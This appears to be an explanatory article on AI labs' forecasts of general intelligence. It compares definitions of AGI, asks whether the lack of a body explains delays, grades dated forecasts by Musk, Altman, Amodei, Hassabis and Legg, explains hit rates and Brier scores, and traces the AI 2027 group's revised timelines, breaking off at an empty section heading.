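# AI labs' forecasts of general intelligence: why many have run late, and whether the lack of a body explains it

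## What "general intelligence" means in the forecasts, and whether it includes a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Leaders of these labs have repeatedly said that AGI was a year or a few years away, and several of their dates have passed. Their forecasts were often too early by months or a few years. Most other forecasters instead expected too little progress.

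One explanation for why many forecasts have run late is that human-level intelligence needs a body that can sense and act in the world, which AI models lack. Whether this could explain the delay depends on what the forecasters meant by AGI. If AGI must be able to do physical tasks such as clearing tables and fixing pipes, clumsy robots are enough to delay it. If it only has to think, the lack of a body can matter only by affecting how it thinks. Lab leaders have used several definitions of AGI, and few of them make clear whether physical tasks are included.

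### From text prediction to agents

The systems behind the forecasts are language models. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first trains the network to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible fragment, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the one that actually came next would have scored higher. The developer repeats this over trillions of words. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article, that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this task is special because a model must learn a great deal about the world, as well as grammar, to do it well.

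In a second phase, people or other models rate the network's answers, and developers give it problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a program that must run. Developers then adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions and works through problems. Most current models also take in images, and some take in sound.

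An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and writes an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, such as a web page, an error message or a picture of the screen. The model reads the result and writes the next action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, works this way across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). In a demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it searched for food and booked a tennis court (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

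An agent acts and sees the results, but it acts only on software unless someone connects it to a robot. Its weights also usually stay fixed while it works. It can reread its notes and the record of the session, but it does not learn lastingly from the job as a new employee would. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning, and in at least one of the definitions it counts for much more than manual skill.

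### What the term first named

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. The people who later made it famous did not know of his paper, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind. They wanted a name for a goal the field had stopped pursuing. The field's successes were programs for single jobs such as chess, and Goertzel told Musser that in the lean years of the 1990s, anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

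"General" in this usage meant the opposite of "narrow" and did not set a standard of performance. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" that he expected machines to pass as they improved. The first large language models were general in this sense, though barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite being superhuman at arithmetic. This definition is adequate for describing a research programme but a poor basis for a dated forecast, which needs a criterion that a system either meets or does not. The labs and their observers have since proposed their own criteria.

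### The definitions behind the dates

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves the company plenty of room for interpretation. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, in one country or worldwide, and a great deal of paid work is physical. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

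OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have the looser sense in mind. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview, Altman said in July 2026 that AGI was very near and that robots would have their ChatGPT moment, their breakthrough to mass use, in two to three years. That order makes sense only if AGI, as he means it, does not require capable robots.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use everything available to a person working at a computer, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Unusually, he specifies that the system has no body, though it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

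Google DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis set very different bars for AGI, so their dates for it are not forecasts of the same thing. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He also describes it as a system that no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person. His "full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Hassabis uses "AGI" only for the higher bar. He told an interviewer for CMSWire that he means all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as to solve one.

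Researchers at Google, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, had already tried to clarify this in 2023. Their *Levels of AGI* separates the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them. It grades performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (the median skilled adult) and "expert" (the 90th percentile) up to "superhuman". The researchers counted only non-physical tasks. They rated the chatbots of the day as "emerging AGI", according to *AGI Defined*, a summary from the time.

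*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define the term. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' standard map of human mental abilities, gives each a weight of 10%, and tests machines with tasks adapted from those that psychologists give to people. The models it scored are old by now. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. GPT-5's worst gap was its failure to go on learning, shown by a zero for storing new long-term memories.

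Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to test the mind alone, regardless of the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They could have included them under the theory, since the version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the definition, lists tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities among its sixteen broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). The closest the test comes to bodily skill is measuring how quickly and accurately a system moves a virtual mouse, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that can also do physical work and does almost everything better and more cheaply than people.

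Professional forecasters have also focused on non-physical work. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong record of prediction, asked its panel about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This definition is narrower than the charter's because it excludes manual trades, but it is otherwise much stricter, since AI that fell short in even one desk job would not meet it.

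| Definition | Breadth | Level | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not excluded |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Most relevant fields, and long projects at a computer | Above a Nobel Prize winner | No body; may run robots remotely |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" (The Decoder) | Cognitive tasks most people do | Typical person | Excluded |
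| Hassabis's AGI (CMSWire) | All human cognitive capabilities | The best scientists and artists | Excluded |
| *Levels of AGI* | Wide range of cognitive tasks | Graded, from unskilled person to superhuman | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten broad cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | Excluded on purpose |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded |

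The definitions also differ on independence. OpenAI's charter includes "highly autonomous" in its definition, and Amodei's system works alone for weeks. The psychological approach leaves it unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the approach for this ambiguity.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* makes a milder complaint, that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise with a much lower standard than the public has in mind. The psychologist Gary Marcus has accused even Legg, who has been clearer than most, of changing the standard. When Legg wrote that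 AGI meant beating typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, Marcus objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that the two of them had publicly discussed a different standard the year before. Such changes make forecasts hard to score, but the definitions have changed rather little on whether AGI includes a body.

### A mathematician that cannot clear the table

A system might be able to prove research theorems but not clear a table after dinner. The first ability is no longer hypothetical. In November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed it among several such results from a span of ten days.

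A system that can only prove theorems fails every definition because it lacks breadth. In Hendrycks and colleagues' score, the mathematics section covers arithmetic to calculus and is worth ten points. GPT-5 already had all ten, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its mathematics score.

The more instructive case is a system that proves theorems and also does everything else a capable person can do at a desk. It would comfortably exceed Legg's lower bar for AGI. Planning how to clear a table is arguably a cognitive task, which the system would have to do from a video or a description, but carrying the plates is not. The same goes for *Levels of AGI* and for Hendrycks and colleagues, although a system that could not store new memories could score no more than 90% on their measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would check only desk occupations, so a waiter's physical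 work would not count. Hassabis might still not call the system AGI, but his objection would be that it proves other people's conjectures and has produced no great one of its own.

A system doesn't need a robot arm to meet Amodei's description. But the description includes operating existing robots, so if an engineer connected a good arm and the system still dropped the plates, that would count against it.

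OpenAI's charter has the only definition under which the ability to clear a table could matter directly. Because the definition refers to "most" economically valuable work, failing at one chore wouldn't disqualify a system. But table-clearing belongs to a large class of physical work that includes nursing, building, cooking and repair. A system confined to a screen can qualify only if that class makes up less than half of economically valuable work, and the charter contains no method for measuring its share.

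Older proposals from AI researchers would have been stricter. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the coffee test in its survey. In this test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, and the mathematician would fail before reaching the kitchen.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

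In September 2026, the argument over definitions turned to whether AGI had already arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He left it to others to decide whether the model qualified but added "I think we're there", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Hermes's blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that the principles the company published in April had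 already given AGI less weight than its charter did.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, followed with "AGI has arrived." AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and reviewed the tests that researchers had proposed. Astra did very well on some, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which an agent must work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, had warned against reading a perfect score as proof of AGI, and nobody had direct results for Astra on other proposed tests. The association concluded that no generally accepted test exists. That makes Brockman's statement hard to refute, but also weak evidence. Legg, whose lower threshold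 for AGI is among the easiest to meet, told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

Agüera y Arcas thinks all of the forecasts are late because AGI already exists. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, and he had said much the same in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. He reasons that a chess engine can do only the task it learned, while a language model that learned only prediction can attempt an open-ended range of tasks nobody trained it for. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it gains the broader capacity too. One objection is that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and thought are separable in humans. Agüera y Arcas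 accepts this but replies that language models have no such clean division. His position is consistent as long as "general" means what it meant to the people who popularised the term. But it doesn't address how capable a system must be, which is the subject of nearly all the forecasts lab leaders have made since 2023.

Two veterans of the early AGI community disagree with him. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, considers today's models wasteful because they have to take in the whole internet first. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an odd complaint about human-level AI, since a machine that can do whatever an accomplished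 researcher asks of it, at higher speed, is well past the typical person. The lack of a creative spark is the real objection, and it fits Hassabis's standard. Neither man objects to the lack of a body.

It is also unclear whether one system has to do everything, as most of the definitions seem to require. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may come as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. AGI Society faced a small version of this problem with the proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced that September. It would not credit the achievement to Astra alone, because an unreleased model had produced the proof and Astra had formalised and verified it.

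Little of this dispute is about physical work. A shortage of capable robots could by itself delay AGI under a literal reading of OpenAI's charter or under the coffee test. It could not directly delay the systems that Legg, Hassabis and Amodei have forecast, because their definitions exclude physical work. For systems that only have to think, the lack of a body can explain a delay only if thinking itself requires a body.

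## Which forecasts were missed, met or are still open

The amount of delay to explain depends on which statements count as forecasts. A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain date, and it is wrong if that date passes without it happening. Anthropic made one in March 2025, when it told the US government that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this sentence and notes that no other AI company seems to have an official date.

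A forecast stated as a probability is harder to prove wrong than a flat prediction. Shane Legg has given even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. If 2028 ends without it, that won't make his forecast wrong, because he thought that outcome just as likely. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether a forecaster is accurate. A missed goal doesn't necessarily mean that anyone misjudged the future either, because companies sometimes set goals they don't much expect to meet.

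At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI and SpaceX, called launching solar-powered AI satellites "one of the things we'll be doing with SpaceX within a few years", according to a World Economic Forum transcript. That is close to a promise, though "a few years" sets no exact deadline.

Some famous statements can't be classed as missed, met or open. Sam Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". This describes what OpenAI believed it knew at the time and gives no deadline, though people often cite it as a forecast. A year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be "considerably further out", so no outcome could contradict the statement.

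A real forecast also needs a resolution criterion, which is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that decides whether the forecast came true. Without one, the person grading the forecast has to choose a criterion and may choose the wrong one. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The rise makes Hinton's advice look bad, but it doesn't test his prediction about how well machines would perform.

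### Musk's moving date

Musk's record is the easiest to follow because he keeps naming years. In March 2024 he posted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" and that by 2029 it would probably be smarter than all humans combined (Inquirer, *Elon Musk*, 2024). A month later he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, 2024). Elsewhere in the interview he allowed slightly more time, saying that if AGI meant being smarter than the smartest human, "it's probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk*, 2024).

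Both deadlines have passed, the later one in April 2026. Musk never said how to check the claim, but his later statements are enough to count it as missed. At Davos he said that AI smarter than any human might arrive "by the end of this year" and would come "no later than next year". He also moved his date for AI surpassing humanity as a whole to 2030 or 2031.

On August 31, 2026, Elon Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". The Free Press Journal (2026), in *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*, took this to cover coding, research, writing, legal work and design. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that Musk had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus says he has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and has had no reply.

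The new version of Musk's forecast also excludes physical work, which the 2024 version didn't mention. He soon dropped that exclusion, and by late September he expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

*Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a news item reposted by a forum user, quotes him as writing on November 22 that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". Taken literally, this would mean his August forecast came true 13 months early. But he named no test, and according to the same item he had also welcomed the singularity because of a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software.

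### Agents at work and 90% of the code

Altman's January 2025 post contained one dated statement, that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change the output of companies. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed, which is a little harsh because "may" allows for failure. Companies began using coding agents that year, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a material change.

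Sam Altman's later forecast, for 2030, is still open. He told the newspaper Die Welt in 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (full remark in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). This is a weak commitment, because plenty of software already does things people cannot.

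Dario Amodei's forecast about programming was more precise. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline was therefore September 2025 at the latest. In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* points out that the March forecast was about coding in general.

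Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 is best marked as missed, because he didn't limit it to Anthropic and nobody has shown that AI wrote 90% of the world's code by then. Whether it came true even at Anthropic is disputed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably takes the forecast to be about Anthropic alone and still concludes that it had not come true seven months later. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of forecasts with verdicts, marks it "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. That reason is unconvincing, because a percentage of code sounds very much like a share of lines, and a grader who may replace the metric afterwards can fail almost any forecast.

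Amodei's larger forecast is still open. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but Anthropic later told the government that it expected it by early 2027. To meet the forecast, an AI would need Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, which is a fairly demanding criterion.

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 article, noticed that Amodei had predicted on a podcast in 2023 something that "sure sounded a lot like AGI" in two to three years, and was still saying two to three years about twenty months later. The three years in the first forecast ended in 2026. The commenter's suspicion is reasonable, but sounding like AGI is too loose a criterion for judging whether the forecast was missed.

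### Google DeepMind's later dates

Demis Hassabis has given later dates than his rivals, so none of his forecasts has expired. In autumn 2024 he said AGI could arrive in as little as ten years, and by January 2025 he said it was "probably three to five years away", which means 2028 to 2030. AI Forecast Ledger bases its assessment on a looser 2025 statement of five to ten years.

Legg has changed his forecast the least. On his blog in 2011, he gave a probability distribution for human-level AGI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. His date was still 2028 when The Decoder reported his even odds on minimal AGI. Nobody can check that forecast for another two years.

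### The research intern

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, which is its best-known recent success. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that OpenAI described the intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

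Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI judged the result by its own metrics. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers handed very little high-level planning to agents.

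This fits the definition, since human interns also need supervision, but it would not satisfy anyone who expected an assistant to work unaided for days. The main weakness is that Altman's original remark set no standard beyond "intern-level", and the fuller definition came only with the announcement of success. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if OpenAI had published a test in October 2025 and let someone else run it.

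| Speaker and date | Statement | Deadline | Resolution criterion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | None | Missed |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2027 | None | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | None | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | None | Disputed; marked missed by AI Forecast Ledger |
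| Altman, 2025 | Models that do what people cannot | 2030 | None | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Share of code, but not whose | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Early 2027 | Nobel level in most disciplines | Open |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | All human cognitive abilities | Open |
| Legg | 50% chance of minimal AGI | 2028 | Cognitive tasks most people can do | Open |
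| Altman for OpenAI, October 2025 | Intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | OpenAI's own definition | Met, by OpenAI's account |
| Altman for OpenAI, October 2025 | "A legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | None at the time | Open |

Musk's is the only missed forecast in the table that concerns general intelligence itself. The other forecasts of AGI or powerful AI are still open, though Anthropic's has only a few months left.

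### How to score a forecaster

The simplest score is a hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. In its August 15, 2026 issue, AI Forecast Ledger tracked twelve forecasts. Five had reached a verdict and one of those was a hit, so the rate was 20%. The site rightly left out the seven that were still open. Counting them as failures would have lowered the rate to 8% (1 in 12), and counting them as successes would have raised it to 67% (8 in 12). Neither figure would measure forecasting skill, because the outcomes of those seven are not yet known.

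Leaving out open forecasts skews the count, though, because the forecasts with the nearest deadlines are settled first, and those are often the boldest. A 2024 forecast of AGI by 2025 already counts as a miss, while a forecast of AGI by 2030 is left out even though it may turn out to be just as wrong.

The site's hit rate also doesn't measure the labs' accuracy, because it includes forecasts by other people. Its one hit, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is credited to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and one of its misses is Hinton's. All three of the site's settled forecasts from lab leaders were misses. If the site counted OpenAI's intern goal as a hit, the labs would have one hit in four. The sample is tiny, and the site chooses what it calls the "loudest" predictions.

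Forecasters use the Brier score to grade probabilities. Each forecast has a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and an outcome *o* that equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two people forecast the same three events, and two of them happen. The first person said 90% each time and scores (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81) / 3, or about 0.28. The second said 60% each time and scores (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.23. Both thought every event was likely, but the second did better because the first was too sure about the one that didn't happen. The first person would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

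Lab leaders rarely give probabilities, so scoring their forecasts this way means converting their words into numbers. Musk's 2024 forecast scores 0.49 if his "probably" meant 70%, and 0.30 if it meant 55%. Altman's "may" could mean almost any probability.

The slippage factor measures lateness by dividing the time a milestone took, counted from the date of the forecast, by the time the forecast allowed. In late October 2025, OpenAI set a target of September 2026 for its intern goal, which allowed about eleven months. It announced success in early September, so the factor was about 1 or slightly less.

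A second case involves a more modest slowdown. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Its creators' follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), compared the scenario with events and estimated that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in 24 months. If progress runs at a steady 90% of the expected pace, the milestone takes 24 / 0.9, or about 27 months. At 70%, it takes 24 / 0.7, or about 34 months. The slippage factor is between 1.1 and 1.4. The forecast is three to ten months late and would be recorded as "missed" in a hit rate, even though the forecaster understood the trend fairly well.

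For a forecast that is still open, we can calculate only a minimum factor. Musk's April 2024 forecast allowed about 21 months, and 32 have passed, so its factor is at least 1.5 unless one accepts his recent announcement. If AI surpasses every human at the end of 2027, as he now expects, the factor will be a little over 2.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and by his account only slightly. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

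The largest error came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Counted to that announcement, it took 21 months against more than 29 years, a slippage factor of about 0.06. (A median is not quite a deadline, but the comparison gives an idea of the size of the error.)

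Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take humans three hours, and it reached that level in April.

Todd reports that some of his own forecasts underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by December 2027. AI did solve one, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, where 0 is best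 and 1 is worst.

He gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend lasted. He had also overlooked that on a curve like this, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Todd has a stake in finding that the bosses of AI companies were nearly right, because it helps to vindicate him. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of believing the bosses' hype. He also mixes informal expectations with formal forecasts. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he gave and two were much too slow. But most of his evidence is easy to check, and he reports the forecasts that complicate his argument. For example, his revenue prediction for 2026 may prove too high,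 and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

His verdict on company leaders is a rule of thumb. He writes that anyone who had taken their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well, which is one to three times as long as forecast. If the same ratio applies to longer forecasts, something predicted within two years could take as long as six. If the leaders are up to a year late whatever the horizon, it would take three years at most. "Only a little" too optimistic describes the second case much better, but too few long-range forecasts have expired to show which case is right.

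Some other forecasts were closer to the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey predictions for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, respondents expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The one large error was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where the forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts were easier than most of the ones Todd examined because they looked only about a year ahead. Predicting a benchmark score is also different from predicting when AGI will arrive.

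### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI 2027 team has documented its changes of mind more fully than most forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo had attracted attention with an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", which according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* could almost pass for a history of the years that followed. OpenAI hired him, and after leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027.

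The year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly the authors' mode, the single year they considered most likely for AGI, though many readers took it as a firm prediction. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Because the distribution has a long tail, someone can think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still expect AGI to arrive after it. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, when the group published new estimates, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported a much bigger delay than there had been.

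The group uses AGI to mean a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are the medians that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have given for it:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
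| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's date moved almost three decades earlier in four years, at first because he had badly underestimated progress on two academic benchmarks. During 2025, he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later. Kokotajlo wrote that November that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model from that December, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The date changed in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before coding was fully automated.

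After lengthening, their dates had shortened slightly by August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, by mid-2027 a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. At 60% of the pace, that would happen in early 2028. Revenue was ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

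The biggest change came on November 10, 2026, just after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November.

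All of these forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they moved too far. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect AGI later mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance in everything else. METR's report doesn't cover that step, which may require data from fields where experience is slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many of the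 people revising their dates are adjusting for news they should have taken into account months earlier.

Tadepalli's objection is strong against the 35–65% figure but weaker against the forecast of an AI researcher, which METR's evidence mainly concerns. The group's reversals are also a reason to treat any of its dates as tentative. In 19 months Kokotajlo's estimate went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back. AI 2027's central date is still open, and the group considers it about as likely as not, though a year earlier, in November 2025, it would have been natural to count the forecast among those that had run late.

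### The panel that says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives far later dates. In results published in June 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the panel's threshold of the 90th percentile in every desk occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2047. Both dates assume that AI reaches the threshold this century, so allowing for a real chance that it doesn't would make the medians later.

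Different definitions explain little of the gap with the labs. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, though "virtually all" is slightly looser than "every". They still think AI may reach it about twenty years sooner. Anthropic's official date, for Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, is earlier still.

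The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's revenue figures, the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. Its members also have a record of forecasting too low, and Todd, who belongs to the panel, lists several of its low forecasts. These are good reasons to expect the panel's dates to move earlier. They are weaker evidence that the labs' dates are right, because nearly all of the panel's scored errors are about benchmarks and revenue. It did better on employment and GDP, which would have to change if AI replaced every desk job.

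## How forecasts come to be too early

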